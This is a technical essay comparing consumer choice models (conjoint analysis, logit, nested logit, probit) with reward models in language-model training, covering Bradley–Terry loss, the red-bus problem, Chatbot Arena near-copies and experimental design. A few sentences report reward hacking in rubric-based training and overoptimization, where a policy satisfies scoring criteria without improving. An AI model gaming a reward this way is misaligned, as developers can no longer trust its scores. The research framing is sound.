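# What consumer choice modeling teaches about extrapolation in reward models

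## Choice models, reward models and the kinds of extrapolation

Consumer choice modeling is a family of statistical methods for estimating what people value from the options they choose. Researchers in marketing and transport have used them since the early 1970s, often to forecast demand for something that did not yet exist, such as a rail line still under construction or a credit card with a new mix of benefits. A reward model does a related job in artificial intelligence. Usually a large neural network, it gives an AI system's output a numerical score, and developers train it on human judgments about which of two outputs is better. They then train or select another AI model, the policy, so that its outputs score highly.

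Consumer choice modeling and reward modeling both collect a limited number of choices and then extrapolate, meaning they predict choices outside that data. They also share most of their statistical methods. Choice modelers have the longer record, about five decades, and in some cases they have compared their forecasts with what people later did. How far their findings apply to reward models depends on what each study extrapolated to and on how closely a text resembles a product.

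### A conjoint question

Conjoint analysis, the marketing branch of the field, uses surveys to infer the value of a product's features from judgments of whole products. Researchers call a feature an attribute (such as annual price), each value it can take a level (such as $20), and a complete product description a profile. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, describe a credit-card study with 12 attributes and 35 levels in all. One profile cost $20 a year and came with $50,000 of travel accident insurance and airport club admission at $2 a visit, but only airlines, hotels and car rental firms accepted it. Another cost $50 a year and had no accident insurance, but it offered round-the-clock message forwarding, a medical and legal referral network and a discounted airport limousine. Airlines, hotels, car rental firms and most restaurants accepted it.

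In choice-based conjoint analysis, a respondent sees two or more such profiles side by side and picks one. (The credit-card respondents instead rated how likely they were to subscribe to each card, from 0 to 100. Ratings were the older practice, and choice-based studies took off in the 1980s.) Someone who picks the $50 card has shown that the extra services outweigh $30 and the lost insurance. The analyst learns little from one choice, but after many choices, with the attributes varying independently, can estimate a part-worth for every level, which is that level's contribution to the option's utility. Adding up part-worths gives a utility for any card that the levels can describe.

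There are 186,624 such cards. A set of 64 profiles, under 0.04 percent of the total, was enough to estimate each level's separate contribution, and each respondent judged only eight of them. So almost any prediction from the study concerns a card that nobody evaluated. Extending the results from the 64 to the rest depends on the assumption that part-worths add, so that cheap club admission is worth the same on a free card as on a $100 one.

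### From utility to choice probability

People do not choose like adding machines, and the analyst never sees everything that moves them. The random utility model deals with both problems by splitting the utility of option i into two parts:

U(i) = V(i) + ε(i)

V(i) is the systematic utility, here the sum of the part-worths, and the error ε(i) covers everything else. The person picks the option with the highest total. To calculate choice probabilities, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the errors. The convenient assumption is that they are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−μx)). A larger scale μ means smaller errors relative to the systematic utilities.

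Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, starts from two options. A person picks A over B when ε(B) − ε(A) is smaller than V(A) − V(B). The difference between two independent Gumbel errors with the same μ follows the logistic distribution, so

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ[V(A) − V(B)])) = exp(μV(A)) / (exp(μV(A)) + exp(μV(B)))

With more options, i wins if it beats the best of its rivals. The probability that all the rivals fall below x is the product of their separate probabilities, and that product simplifies to exp(−exp(−μx) · Σ exp(μV(j))), with the sum running over the rivals. This is again a Gumbel curve, only shifted. The best rival therefore behaves like a single rival whose systematic utility M satisfies exp(μM) = Σ exp(μV(j)). Putting M into the two-option formula gives the logit model:

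P(i) = exp(μV(i)) / Σ exp(μV(j)), summed over every option on offer

In an invented example, μ is 1, the $50 card has a utility of 1.5 and the $20 card has a utility of 1.0. People then choose the $50 card 62 percent of the time. Doubling μ raises this to 73 percent, although the part-worths stay the same. If μ is 1 and a third card with a utility of 1.0 is added, the shares become 45, 27 and 27 percent. The odds between the original two cards don't change. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), and it is doubtful when the new card closely resembles one of the original two.

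Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models* that only differences in utility matter in the formula, so adding the same amount to every option's utility changes no prediction. The formula also includes μ and V only as a product. A large estimated part-worth can therefore come from a person who cares a great deal about the attribute or from one who answers very consistently, and the analyst cannot tell which from a single set of choices.

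### The same formula inside a reward model

The two-option formula is also the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. In *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Lambert describes it as the backbone of reward modeling.

Training data for a reward model consists of a prompt, two responses, and a person's verdict on which is better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a user who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a reason and a new deadline. The other advises the student to say they were busy, because professors have to deal with it. If the annotator prefers the apology, training should push its score up relative to the other. The network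 assigns each response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and training minimizes the average over all comparisons of

−log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)])) ]

The quantity inside the logarithm is the two-option logit probability with μ set to 1. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the same random utility model with Gumbel errors. Training a reward model is thus maximum likelihood estimation of a logit model in which the reward is the utility, and a neural network computes it instead of a sum of part-worths.

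Reward models that use the logit formula also share its limits. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all the scores for that prompt does not change the loss. Zeng and colleagues note that many reward functions fit the data equally well unless the analyst fixes the score of some reference response. So if a coding answer scores 3 and a poem scores 2, this does not establish that people like the coding answer more. The network's scores may happen to be comparable across prompts, but training on these comparisons does not ensure it.

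In the standard procedure, developers start from a language model that they have already trained to imitate good demonstrations. This starting model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy toward higher scores. A penalty, weighted by a number β, grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. The exact solution to this problem is

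π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and π the trained policy. That is a logit formula again, with reward as the utility, 1/β as the scale, and the starting model's own habits as weights. As β shrinks, the policy concentrates on whatever has the highest score, including outputs unlike anything the annotators compared. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, rearranges the equation to express differences in reward through the policy's own probabilities, and then trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It has no separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood and the assumptions behind it.

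### Where the two fields came from

Choice models and reward models both have their origins in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgement", and in 1959 Duncan Luce set out a general theory of probabilistic choice. Daniel McFadden grounded the logit model in economic theory in 1974, work that later earned him a Nobel prize. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the psychologists treated an individual's choice as random in itself, while McFadden treated it as determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know about people and options. Annotation data contains both kinds of randomness, since the same annotator gives different answers on different days and different annotators want different things. A pooled reward model combines both in one error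 term.

McFadden's practical motive was a forecasting problem. He recalls in Access Magazine that the dominant tool around 1970 predicted flows between city zones from the zones' sizes and the travel time between them, and was not useful for forecasting an entirely new rail system. He proposed modeling individual travelers instead, and tried the idea on the Bay Area's BART line before it opened.

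Conjoint analysis began separately, with a 1964 paper by Luce and John Tukey on the mathematics of measurement. Paul Green and Vithala Rao brought it to marketing in a 1971 article. Green (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, calls the article a first attempt to explore the technique for measuring preferences in that field. The early programs used rankings, but practitioners soon found that ratings with ordinary regression did about as well. Choice-based conjoint combined the designed profiles from Green's line of work with the logit model from McFadden's.

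In AI, Paul Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* in 2017, and by 2022 OpenAI was using human rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert criticizes what this work took from economics. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies representing preferences with a single utility number only if they satisfy certain axioms. Lambert thinks essentially none of these axioms hold for annotators, whose preferences change over time, depend on framing, are sometimes circular, and have many dimensions.

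McFadden accepts that travelers' perceptions control their choices and that context shifts those perceptions. He still expects simple utility models to be approximately right, because people learn rules that keep them from straying too far from their own interest. That argument is stronger for commuters who make the same trip every day than for annotators who read an unfamiliar answer once.

### Learned reward models in 2026

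Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. When a program can check an answer, by comparing it with a known solution to a math problem or by running tests on code, developers mostly use that check as the reward. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's open models, describes reinforcement learning from automatically verifiable rewards as the primary training stage, with RLHF as a separate later stage to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. Its successor, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), extends the verifiable-reward stage to chat and safety.

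Rubrics fall between automatic checks and learned reward models. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs, and trace its spread from evaluation, its main use up to 2023, into training. A language model judges the response on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into one number. This brings reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends strongly on the quality of the judge.

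Rubrics state values up front, as do the "self-explicated" methods that conjoint researchers have had since the 1980s, in which respondents rate the levels and importance of each attribute directly instead of having them inferred from choices. Rubrics do not remove the problem of predicting beyond the data, because a policy can learn to satisfy the criteria without getting better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the model from before training, even when a stronger verifier had supplied the reward.

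Learned reward models are still used for tasks that no program can check, but they are now often generative. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a judgment, while the older kind only outputs a number. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another model report, describes rule-based checkers for logic and code, a rubric judge for research reports, and, for other unverifiable tasks, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. Its developers trained the generative reward model on pairwise preferences with a Bradley–Terry type of loss. Kili Technology, a data-labeling vendor, reports that DeepSeek-V4 also replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for hard-to-verify tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) says that preference-based reward models apply almost anywhere but need preference data and can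 be opaque. Learned reward models are now used mostly where no independent check exists, which is also where a bad extrapolation is hardest to notice.

### How a text differs from a credit card

In a conjoint study, the researcher chooses the attributes that describe the product, drawing on focus groups, interviews and company expertise. Respondents see those attributes and little else, and the experimental design keeps the attribute levels uncorrelated. A reward model is trained on texts, which don't come with a list of attributes. Length, accuracy, tone and formatting may be correlated in the sampled responses, and the reward model has to learn from the words which of them mattered to the annotator. If the longer answers in the data were usually also more complete, the comparisons contain little evidence about how people would judge a long but incomplete answer.

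The models also differ in size. The credit-card model has 35 levels across 12 attributes, and because only differences within an attribute count, it has 23 free part-worths for each person. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a reward model with 235 billion parameters. Koyejo observes that most machine learning applications pool people together, and here too everyone shares the same parameters. A model that only adds part-worths will miss any case where the effect of one attribute depends on another. A network with billions of parameters can represent such cases, but it can represent accidents of its training data equally well.

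Conjoint data and annotator data can also differ in whose preferences they record. A conjoint respondent picks the card they would carry themselves, while an annotator often judges which answer would serve somebody else, following pages of instructions about what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. Labs normally keep these instructions private, although OpenAI made an early exception when it released the ones for InstructGPT. Lambert lists two open questions about annotators, which are whether they follow the instructions or their own values, and whether judgments they make at work carry over to end users. A reward model can therefore predict annotators' choices very well and still mispredict what users prefer.

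Finally, the two fields use their estimates differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, which aims to recover preferences from data, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, which typically takes the objective as given and looks for the best policy. Reward modeling combines the two by estimating preferences from data and then using the estimates as the objective for a policy. A marketing team usually runs a few candidate products through a simulator and discusses the results. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model throughout training and keeps adjusting the policy toward outputs that score well.

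### Six kinds of extrapolation

The evidence on how well choice models and reward models generalize covers six kinds of extrapolation. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so asking only whether it generalizes is too coarse.

1. To a changed set of options. The analyst knows how people choose between A and B, and then C arrives or A disappears. The remaining options are exactly what they were. Reward models face a version of this when developers use two-way comparisons to rank a large batch of responses.

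2. To new combinations of attributes, or new levels. Nobody rated a $100 card with free club admission. Analysts routinely interpolate between tested prices; a price above the highest one tested is a bigger leap. The counterpart for a reward model is an answer longer than any in its data, or one that pairs a confident tone with an error when the annotators rarely saw the two together.

3. To new people. The respondents are a sample, and the buyers are mostly someone else. Even for the respondents themselves, a handful of answers cannot pin down dozens of part-worths, so analysts borrow information from the rest of the sample, usually with hierarchical Bayes methods, which treat each person's part-worths as draws from a population distribution. For reward models the gap runs from a pool of annotators to everyone who uses the product.

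4. To new questions of the same kind. The people, the attributes and the format stay the same and only the particular question is new. Researchers test this with holdout tasks, questions they keep out of the estimation. Accuracy on unseen comparisons is the same test for a reward model, and it is the mildest of the six.

5. From hypothetical to real settings. Survey answers yield stated preferences and actual behavior yields revealed ones. The two can diverge when money changes hands, a gap known as hypothetical bias. Real choices are the more credible data, but they may not cover the options of interest, which is why anyone runs surveys at all. An annotator who reads medical advice is likewise in a different position from a patient who acts on it.

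6. To options that someone selected because the model scores them highly. Every score contains some error. A search through many options for the highest score will tend to turn up those whose errors point upward, so the winner is on average worse than its score suggests. In reward modeling, overoptimization means pushing the policy toward high scores until true quality stops rising or falls.

Real uses combine these kinds of extrapolation. A bank that searches its simulator for the most attractive card and launches it is relying on a prediction about a new combination of features, for new people, with real money at stake, and it chose that card because the model scored it highest. Reinforcement learning against a reward model relies on much the same extrapolation for every prompt, and the figure developers have available when they use it is often accuracy on held-out comparisons.

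## Theory: predicting choices when the set of options changes

In the invented credit-card example, the logit model predicted that adding a third card would cut the $50 card's share from 62 to 45 percent. The model used no information about the new card except its utility. But suppose the new card is the $20 card with a different picture on the front. People who preferred the $50 card have no new reason to leave it, so its share should stay near 62 percent while the two $20 cards split the rest. A bank that relied on the logit forecast would expect the new card to draw customers from the $50 card, but nearly all of the new card's customers would come from the original $20 card.

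### Why logit gets the red bus wrong

The mistake comes from IIA, which follows from the logit formula in one step. Every option's probability has the same sum in its denominator, so dividing one probability by another cancels the sum:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(μV(i)) / exp(μV(j)) = exp(μ[V(i) − V(j)])

No third option appears on the right-hand side, so a new option takes the same proportion of choices from every existing option, however closely it resembles one of them.

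The economist Gérard Debreu objected to this in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music as the near-identical options. Transport researchers retell the story with buses. In *Nested logit*, Bierlaire supposes that a car and a blue bus take equally long and that only travel time enters the utility, so commuters split evenly between them. If the operator adds a red bus that differs only in color, logit predicts a third for each option, because the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay at one to one and the two buses have the same utility. This would mean that a third of drivers give up the car when a bus of another color is added. A sensible forecast is 50 percent for the car and 25 percent for each bus.

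The problem is in the errors, not the utilities. A bus's error term covers everything about buses that the analyst left out, such as waiting in the rain or having time to read. A commuter who hates waiting will hate it for either bus, so the two errors should be nearly the same, but logit draws them independently. Two equally good buses then behave like one option whose utility is higher by ln(2)/μ. That increase is reasonable when the new option is different in kind, because some people will like it for reasons the analyst can't see, but not when it is the same bus in another color. According to the manual for the statistics program Stata, only models with independent errors have the IIA property, so IIA is exactly as plausible as that independence.

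A neural network can compute much subtler utilities than a sum of part-worths. But as long as it scores each response on its own and the errors stay independent, the odds between two responses still cannot depend on which other responses are available.

### Nested logit, probit and mixed logit

The nested logit model puts similar options into groups, or nests, and lets the options in a nest share part of their error. A dissimilarity parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they share. At 1 the errors are independent, and near 0 they are almost identical. In the lecture notes *Generalized Extreme Value Models*, the choice has two steps. With μ set to 1 and every nest treated as equally attractive apart from its contents, the formulas are

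P(i, given its nest) = exp(V(i)/λ) / Σ exp(V(j)/λ), summed over the nest

I = ln Σ exp(V(j)/λ), summed over the nest

P(nest) = exp(λI) / Σ exp(λI), summed over all nests

The inclusive value I measures how attractive a nest is as a whole. If the car and both buses have a utility of 0, the bus nest has an inclusive value of ln 2 and a weight of 2^λ, and the car has a weight of 1.

| Model | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
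|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | – |
| Logit (λ = 1) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nested logit, λ = 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% |
| Nested logit, λ close to 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

When people choose between just two options from the same nest, the choice of nest drops out:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(i) − V(j)]/λ))

This is the ordinary two-option formula with the utility gap divided by λ. A λ of 0.5 therefore has the same effect as doubling μ, which raised the better card's share from 62 to 73 percent. If a red bus is two minutes faster than an otherwise identical blue one, nearly everyone takes the red bus, but making a bus two minutes faster persuades only a few drivers to switch, because cars and buses differ in many other ways. Similar options therefore compete mainly with each other, and small differences between them decide the choice more often.

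Nested logit requires the analyst to decide which options belong together, and IIA still holds between options in the same nest. The probit model is more flexible because it gives the errors a joint normal distribution in which each pair of options can have its own correlation. However, its choice probabilities have no simple formula, and the number of correlations grows with the square of the number of options.

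Mixed logit instead lets part-worths vary between people. If half of all commuters strongly prefer buses and the other half strongly prefer cars, then when a red bus is added, the bus riders divide between the two buses and few drivers switch. The population's combined choice shares can therefore violate IIA even if each commuter's choices satisfy it.

### What pairwise comparisons cannot reveal

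Each of these repairs requires data that show which options compete most closely. Reward models mostly learn from pairwise comparisons, and Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that such comparisons are not enough to recover the correlations in a probit model.

Pairwise choices, however many are collected, can't always determine how people will choose among three options. Suppose a survey offers commuters only two options at a time. They split evenly between the car and the blue bus, between the car and the red bus, and between the two buses, since nobody cares about the color. A model with independent errors fits these results, and so does a model in which the two buses have the same error. But when all three options are available, the first model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each, while the second predicts that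 50 percent will choose the car and 25 percent each bus.

The problem persists when the options differ in average utility. In a probit model,

P(i over j) = Φ([m(i) − m(j)] / s(i, j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, m is an option's average utility and s(i, j) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two errors. That standard deviation shrinks as the errors become more correlated. Each pairwise probability reveals only the ratio. A lopsided result can mean a large difference in average utility or a small difference between options that are very alike. With three options there are three ratios and, after fixing the zero point and the unit of utility, four unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that for any three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations reproduce the same pairwise probabilities.

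Choices of the best among three options supply the missing information. Only differences in utility affect a choice, so three normally distributed utilities can be reduced to a normal distribution on a plane. Three lines divide the plane into six regions, one for each ranking of the options. The shares of the distribution in these regions determine its position and shape, and the correlations can be calculated from the shape. With more than three options, the analyst works out each triple and links the triples through the options they share.

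The number of choices this requires grows roughly with the square of the number of options, and every pair must appear in enough triples. That is practical for a restaurant menu, but annotators usually see a given chatbot response only once. A reward model would therefore have to predict from the text which responses have correlated errors, and the proof does not cover how accurate those predictions would be.

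In simulations, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. When all items were equally popular on average but tastes for them were strongly correlated, logit was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. A probit model trained on pairs did no better, but one trained on choices among three items reached 79 percent. The differences were much smaller on real data. On a dataset where everyone ranked the same set of sushi, accuracy rose from 66 percent with logit to 68 percent with the three-way probit. On joke ratings and two movie datasets, the two models were within about one percentage point of each other, because some items are more popular than others and logit captures that well.

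### Training language models on ranked choices

For InstructGPT, OpenAI split its annotators' rankings of responses into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) instead keeps the larger sets whole. Its method, an extension of direct preference optimization (DPO), generates several responses to each prompt and trains a language model on either the best response in the set or the best two in order.

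They compared two choice models. One was the ordinary logit model, applied first to the whole set and then to the responses that remained after removing the winner. The other, Mallows-RMJ, uses only the order of the responses in a ranking, not the size of the differences in quality. The probability of choosing a response falls by a constant factor for each response in the set that ranks above it.

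The main experiment started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model judged the trained models' answers against reference answers on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Logit, best response | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Logit, best two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
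| Mallows-RMJ on pairs | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Raw win rates are higher with ranked choices, but on AlpacaEval 2 the advantage almost disappears after adjusting for length, so much of it may come from longer answers. Mallows-RMJ also did well on pairs alone, so the larger sets do not fully explain its lead over DPO. Ranking more responses did not steadily improve results. With five responses per prompt, ranking the best two was enough on AlpacaEval 2, and ranking three gave a slightly higher score on Arena-Hard.

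These results don't show whether IIA causes problems in language-model training. The rankings came from an existing reward model, not from people. That model scores each response independently of the others, so its rankings can't show the red-bus effect. Neither choice model was designed to capture the effect. Logit assumes IIA. In Mallows-RMJ, the odds between two responses change when a third ranks between them, but it makes no difference whether the third resembles either of them. The experiment is therefore evidence about richer labels as training data, and evidence for modeling correlations has to come from other work.

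### The attraction effect

Adding a third option can also change people's preferences between the first two. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, studied choices between two products, a target and a competitor, and then added a decoy that was inferior to the target but not to the competitor. In an invented example, one beer costs $5 and has a quality rating of 50, and another costs $7 and has a rating of 70. A decoy at $7.50 with a rating of 65 is worse than the $7 beer on both price and quality, but has a higher rating than the $5 beer.

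The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice* reports that adding the decoy made people more likely to choose the target in every product category except lottery tickets. It should make little difference, since hardly anyone should want the decoy.

The attraction effect is a deeper problem than the red bus, because a model can reproduce it only if its utilities change with the set of options. Someone who picks the target from three options must like it better than both of the others. If that person's utilities are the same without the decoy, they would also pick the target from the original two. Adding an option can therefore never raise an existing option's share, a property choice theorists call regularity. It holds for every random utility model whose utilities don't depend on the set, including nested logit, probit and mixed logit with any correlations. Nested logit even predicts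 that the decoy will take choices mainly from the target, because the two are similar.

How much this matters for reward models depends on how people see the options. Later experiments mostly failed to find the effect when people tasted a drink instead of reading a quality score, or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph. Annotators who read complete answers are closer to the people who tasted the drink, while those who compare answers by a table of rubric scores are closer to the original participants.

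### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Language models come in families of near-copies, which makes them a good test of the theory. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's leaderboard gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million of these votes, on 129 models, to check whether models from the same family beat each other as often as their scores imply.

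They added a multiplier k to the usual formula:

log-odds that i beats j = k · [s(i) − s(j)]

Here s is a model's score, and k equals 1 for unrelated models. Under nested logit, k is 1/λ. Estimating a separate k for every pair would run into the identification problem, because a lopsided vote could reflect either a large gap in scores or a high k. Bakshi and colleagues avoided this by using public information about the models to group the pairs before looking at any votes, and then estimating one k for each group.

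| Relation between the two models | Pairs | Multiplier (95% interval) | A 70% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 76% |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 74% |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 72% |

Leaving ties aside, voters agreed on the better of two related models more than the models' scores would suggest, and this effect was stronger the closer the relation, as the theory predicts. Llama 3 70B, for instance, won 64.7 percent of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3 percent. Ties were also more common between versions of the same model, at about 44 percent of votes, than between unrelated models, at 35 percent.

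Bakshi and colleagues tested whether the effect would disappear under other analyses. Because models improve over time and the site tests new ones heavily at launch, the researchers fitted a separate score for every model in every week, and the multipliers barely changed. Unrelated models that joined within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so a shared launch date does not produce the effect. Keeping all ties made more difference, lowering the multiplier for versions to 1.21. A smaller release of votes from 2025, on newer models, gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, which are in the same direction but less certain. In that release, similar wording predicted decisive votes better than similar meaning did.

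Correcting for all this improves predictions very little. On held-out votes, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9 percent too close to even, and the correction roughly halved that error. Overall prediction loss fell by only about 0.1 percent, nearly all of it from predicting ties better. When the researchers froze the multipliers and applied them to models released later, the corrected odds were too lopsided, and the researchers could not establish any gain in predicting winners. The leaderboard hardly changed, because about 89 percent of votes are between unrelated models. The largest change was 8 points on the site's Elo scale, and no two related models swapped places.

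A lab that wants to know how often its new model version beats the old one should therefore compare the two directly. In simulations from the fitted model, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Win rates inferred from votes against other models stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes there were.

Arena visitors see only two answers at a time, so their votes can't show how a third would affect their choices. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models judge sets of two and three answers to 200 prompts. In the sets of three, answers A and B appeared with a third answer from either an unrelated model or a close relative of the model that wrote A. Across all prompts, replacing the unrelated model's answer with the relative's raised the log-odds of choosing B over A by 0.10. With three equally strong answers and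 a perfect red-bus effect, the increase would have been ln 2, or 0.69. Within individual prompts, it averaged only 0.03 and could have been zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. The difference seems to arise partly because related models do well and badly on the same prompts, which can break IIA in the totals even when it holds for each prompt.

A leaderboard score summarizes a model across many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. Bakshi and colleagues say their Arena results do not show that reward models have the same fault, and they offer this only as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is reasonable, since training data often pair two responses from the same policy, which are about as similar as two responses get. They tested it on human comparisons of summaries and call the test inconclusive. The multiplier was 1.17 for two samples from one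 policy, but only 1.02, with an interval that included 1, in the data used to train reward models. Across pairs of model-written summaries, more similar texts had lower multipliers, the reverse of the Arena pattern.

### When the correct order is enough

Even if the probabilities are wrong, a reward model may still do its job. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that developers need a reward model to find good responses and not to forecast how many annotators would agree. For that, the learned reward r̂ only has to put any two responses a and b in the same order as the true reward r:

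[r̂(a) − r̂(b)] · [r(a) − r(b)] > 0

Any increasing transformation of the true reward passes this test, however badly it distorts the choice probabilities. To show that the Bradley–Terry formula is unnecessary, Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict, from a response alone, whether it had won its comparison. They then used each model to pick the highest-scoring of 500 responses. Across two datasets and six language models, the classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10 percent of the training labels were wrong.

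The argument is sound for picking one response from a batch. Adding the red bus changes how many people choose the car, but not whether the car is better than the bus. The Arena result supports this, since the odds were inaccurate but the ranking barely changed. However, each Arena model has thousands of votes, while a typical training response appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues also used another reward model as the annotator in their experiments. Its labels contained random mistakes, but there was always a true order for the classifiers to recover.

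In reinforcement learning, the size of reward differences matters as well as their order. With a penalty of weight β for departing from the starting model, the trained policy multiplies that model's probability for each answer by a factor proportional to exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and β is 1. If their rewards differ by 1, the trained policy picks the better answer 73 percent of the time when it writes one of the two. If the reward model inflates the difference to 3, that rises to 95 percent, although the order is unchanged. Developers can correct for this by adjusting β if every difference is too large by the same factor, but no single β works if only the differences between near-copies are too large.

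The sizes of reward differences also matter because one network answers every prompt. Suppose a training update raises the reward for coding answers by 2 points and lowers the reward for medical answers by 1. With equal numbers of each, the average reward rises. Another reward function could rank the answers to each prompt the same way but score the coding improvement as only 0.5, and then the same update would lower the average. Sun and colleagues limit their claim to settings such as picking from samples and contextual bandits, in which the system makes a separate choice for each situation. They also recommend asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. In their simulations, this improved the reward models, most when answers to the same prompt were very similar.

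Ranking responses correctly is also not enough to choose a good set of them. A chatbot that offers a user two drafts should not necessarily offer the two with the highest scores, since they may appeal to the same people. In the sushi data, logit's best menu of two was fatty tuna and regular tuna. The probit model that had learned from three-way choices replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin. Sea urchin divides people, and those who love it tend not to love tuna. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found that more people had their favorite on the menu with sea urchin. An analyst who knew only the correct ranking by average utility would have had no reason to choose that menu.

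Sometimes there is no correct order to learn. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that no set of scores fits such data. To fit each comparison, the winner's score would have to be ln 2 higher than the loser's. These differences would add up to 3 ln 2 around the cycle, but score differences around any cycle add up to zero.

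Whether a reward model encounters such cycles depends partly on how finely it distinguishes answers. If it treats A and C as the same answer, the cycle disappears, but so does the information about people's preferences between them. A more detailed representation keeps that information but exposes more cycles that a single score cannot fit. When Dong and colleagues varied the level of detail on real preferences over jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level.

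## Designed experiments: predicting new combinations of attributes

Suppose a phone maker wants to know how people value price, screen size, battery life and storage, at three levels each, and whether a headphone jack matters to them. These attributes combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 different phones. But if part-worths add, nine of them are enough to predict choices among all 162 phones. Each three-level attribute needs two part-worths, since one level serves as the zero point, and the jack needs one.

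For this to work, the survey questions have to separate the nine numbers from each other, and the part-worths really have to add.

### Choosing the profiles

The researcher chooses the attributes and levels, then decides which profiles to show. In an orthogonal design, each level of one attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute, so no two attributes are correlated. If most of the cheap phones in the survey had small screens, the researcher could not tell whether respondents liked low prices or small screens. For the phones, 18 profiles are enough for an orthogonal design.

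In choice-based studies, the amount that a question reveals also depends on how evenly matched the options are. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for two-option questions:

information = Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

Here d lists the differences between the two options' attributes, p is the probability that the first option is chosen, and the sum runs over all the questions. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the options are equally likely to be chosen, 0.09 when one is chosen 90 percent of the time and 0.01 when one is chosen 99 percent of the time. A question with a predictable answer therefore adds little information about the part-worths. The sum is a matrix, and a D-efficient design is a set of questions that makes its determinant large, which keeps the joint uncertainty about all the part-worths small. Because p depends on the part-worths, which the study is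 meant to estimate, researchers start from guesses, often from a pilot survey.

Researchers often exclude profiles that make no sense, such as the best phone in every respect at the lowest price. Suppose a survey has two prices and two screen qualities, but leaves out the cheap phone with the good screen and shows the other three phones equally often. Price and screen quality then have a correlation of 0.5, which raises the variance of each estimated effect by a third. The survey also contains no evidence about the excluded phone, so any prediction about it depends entirely on additivity.

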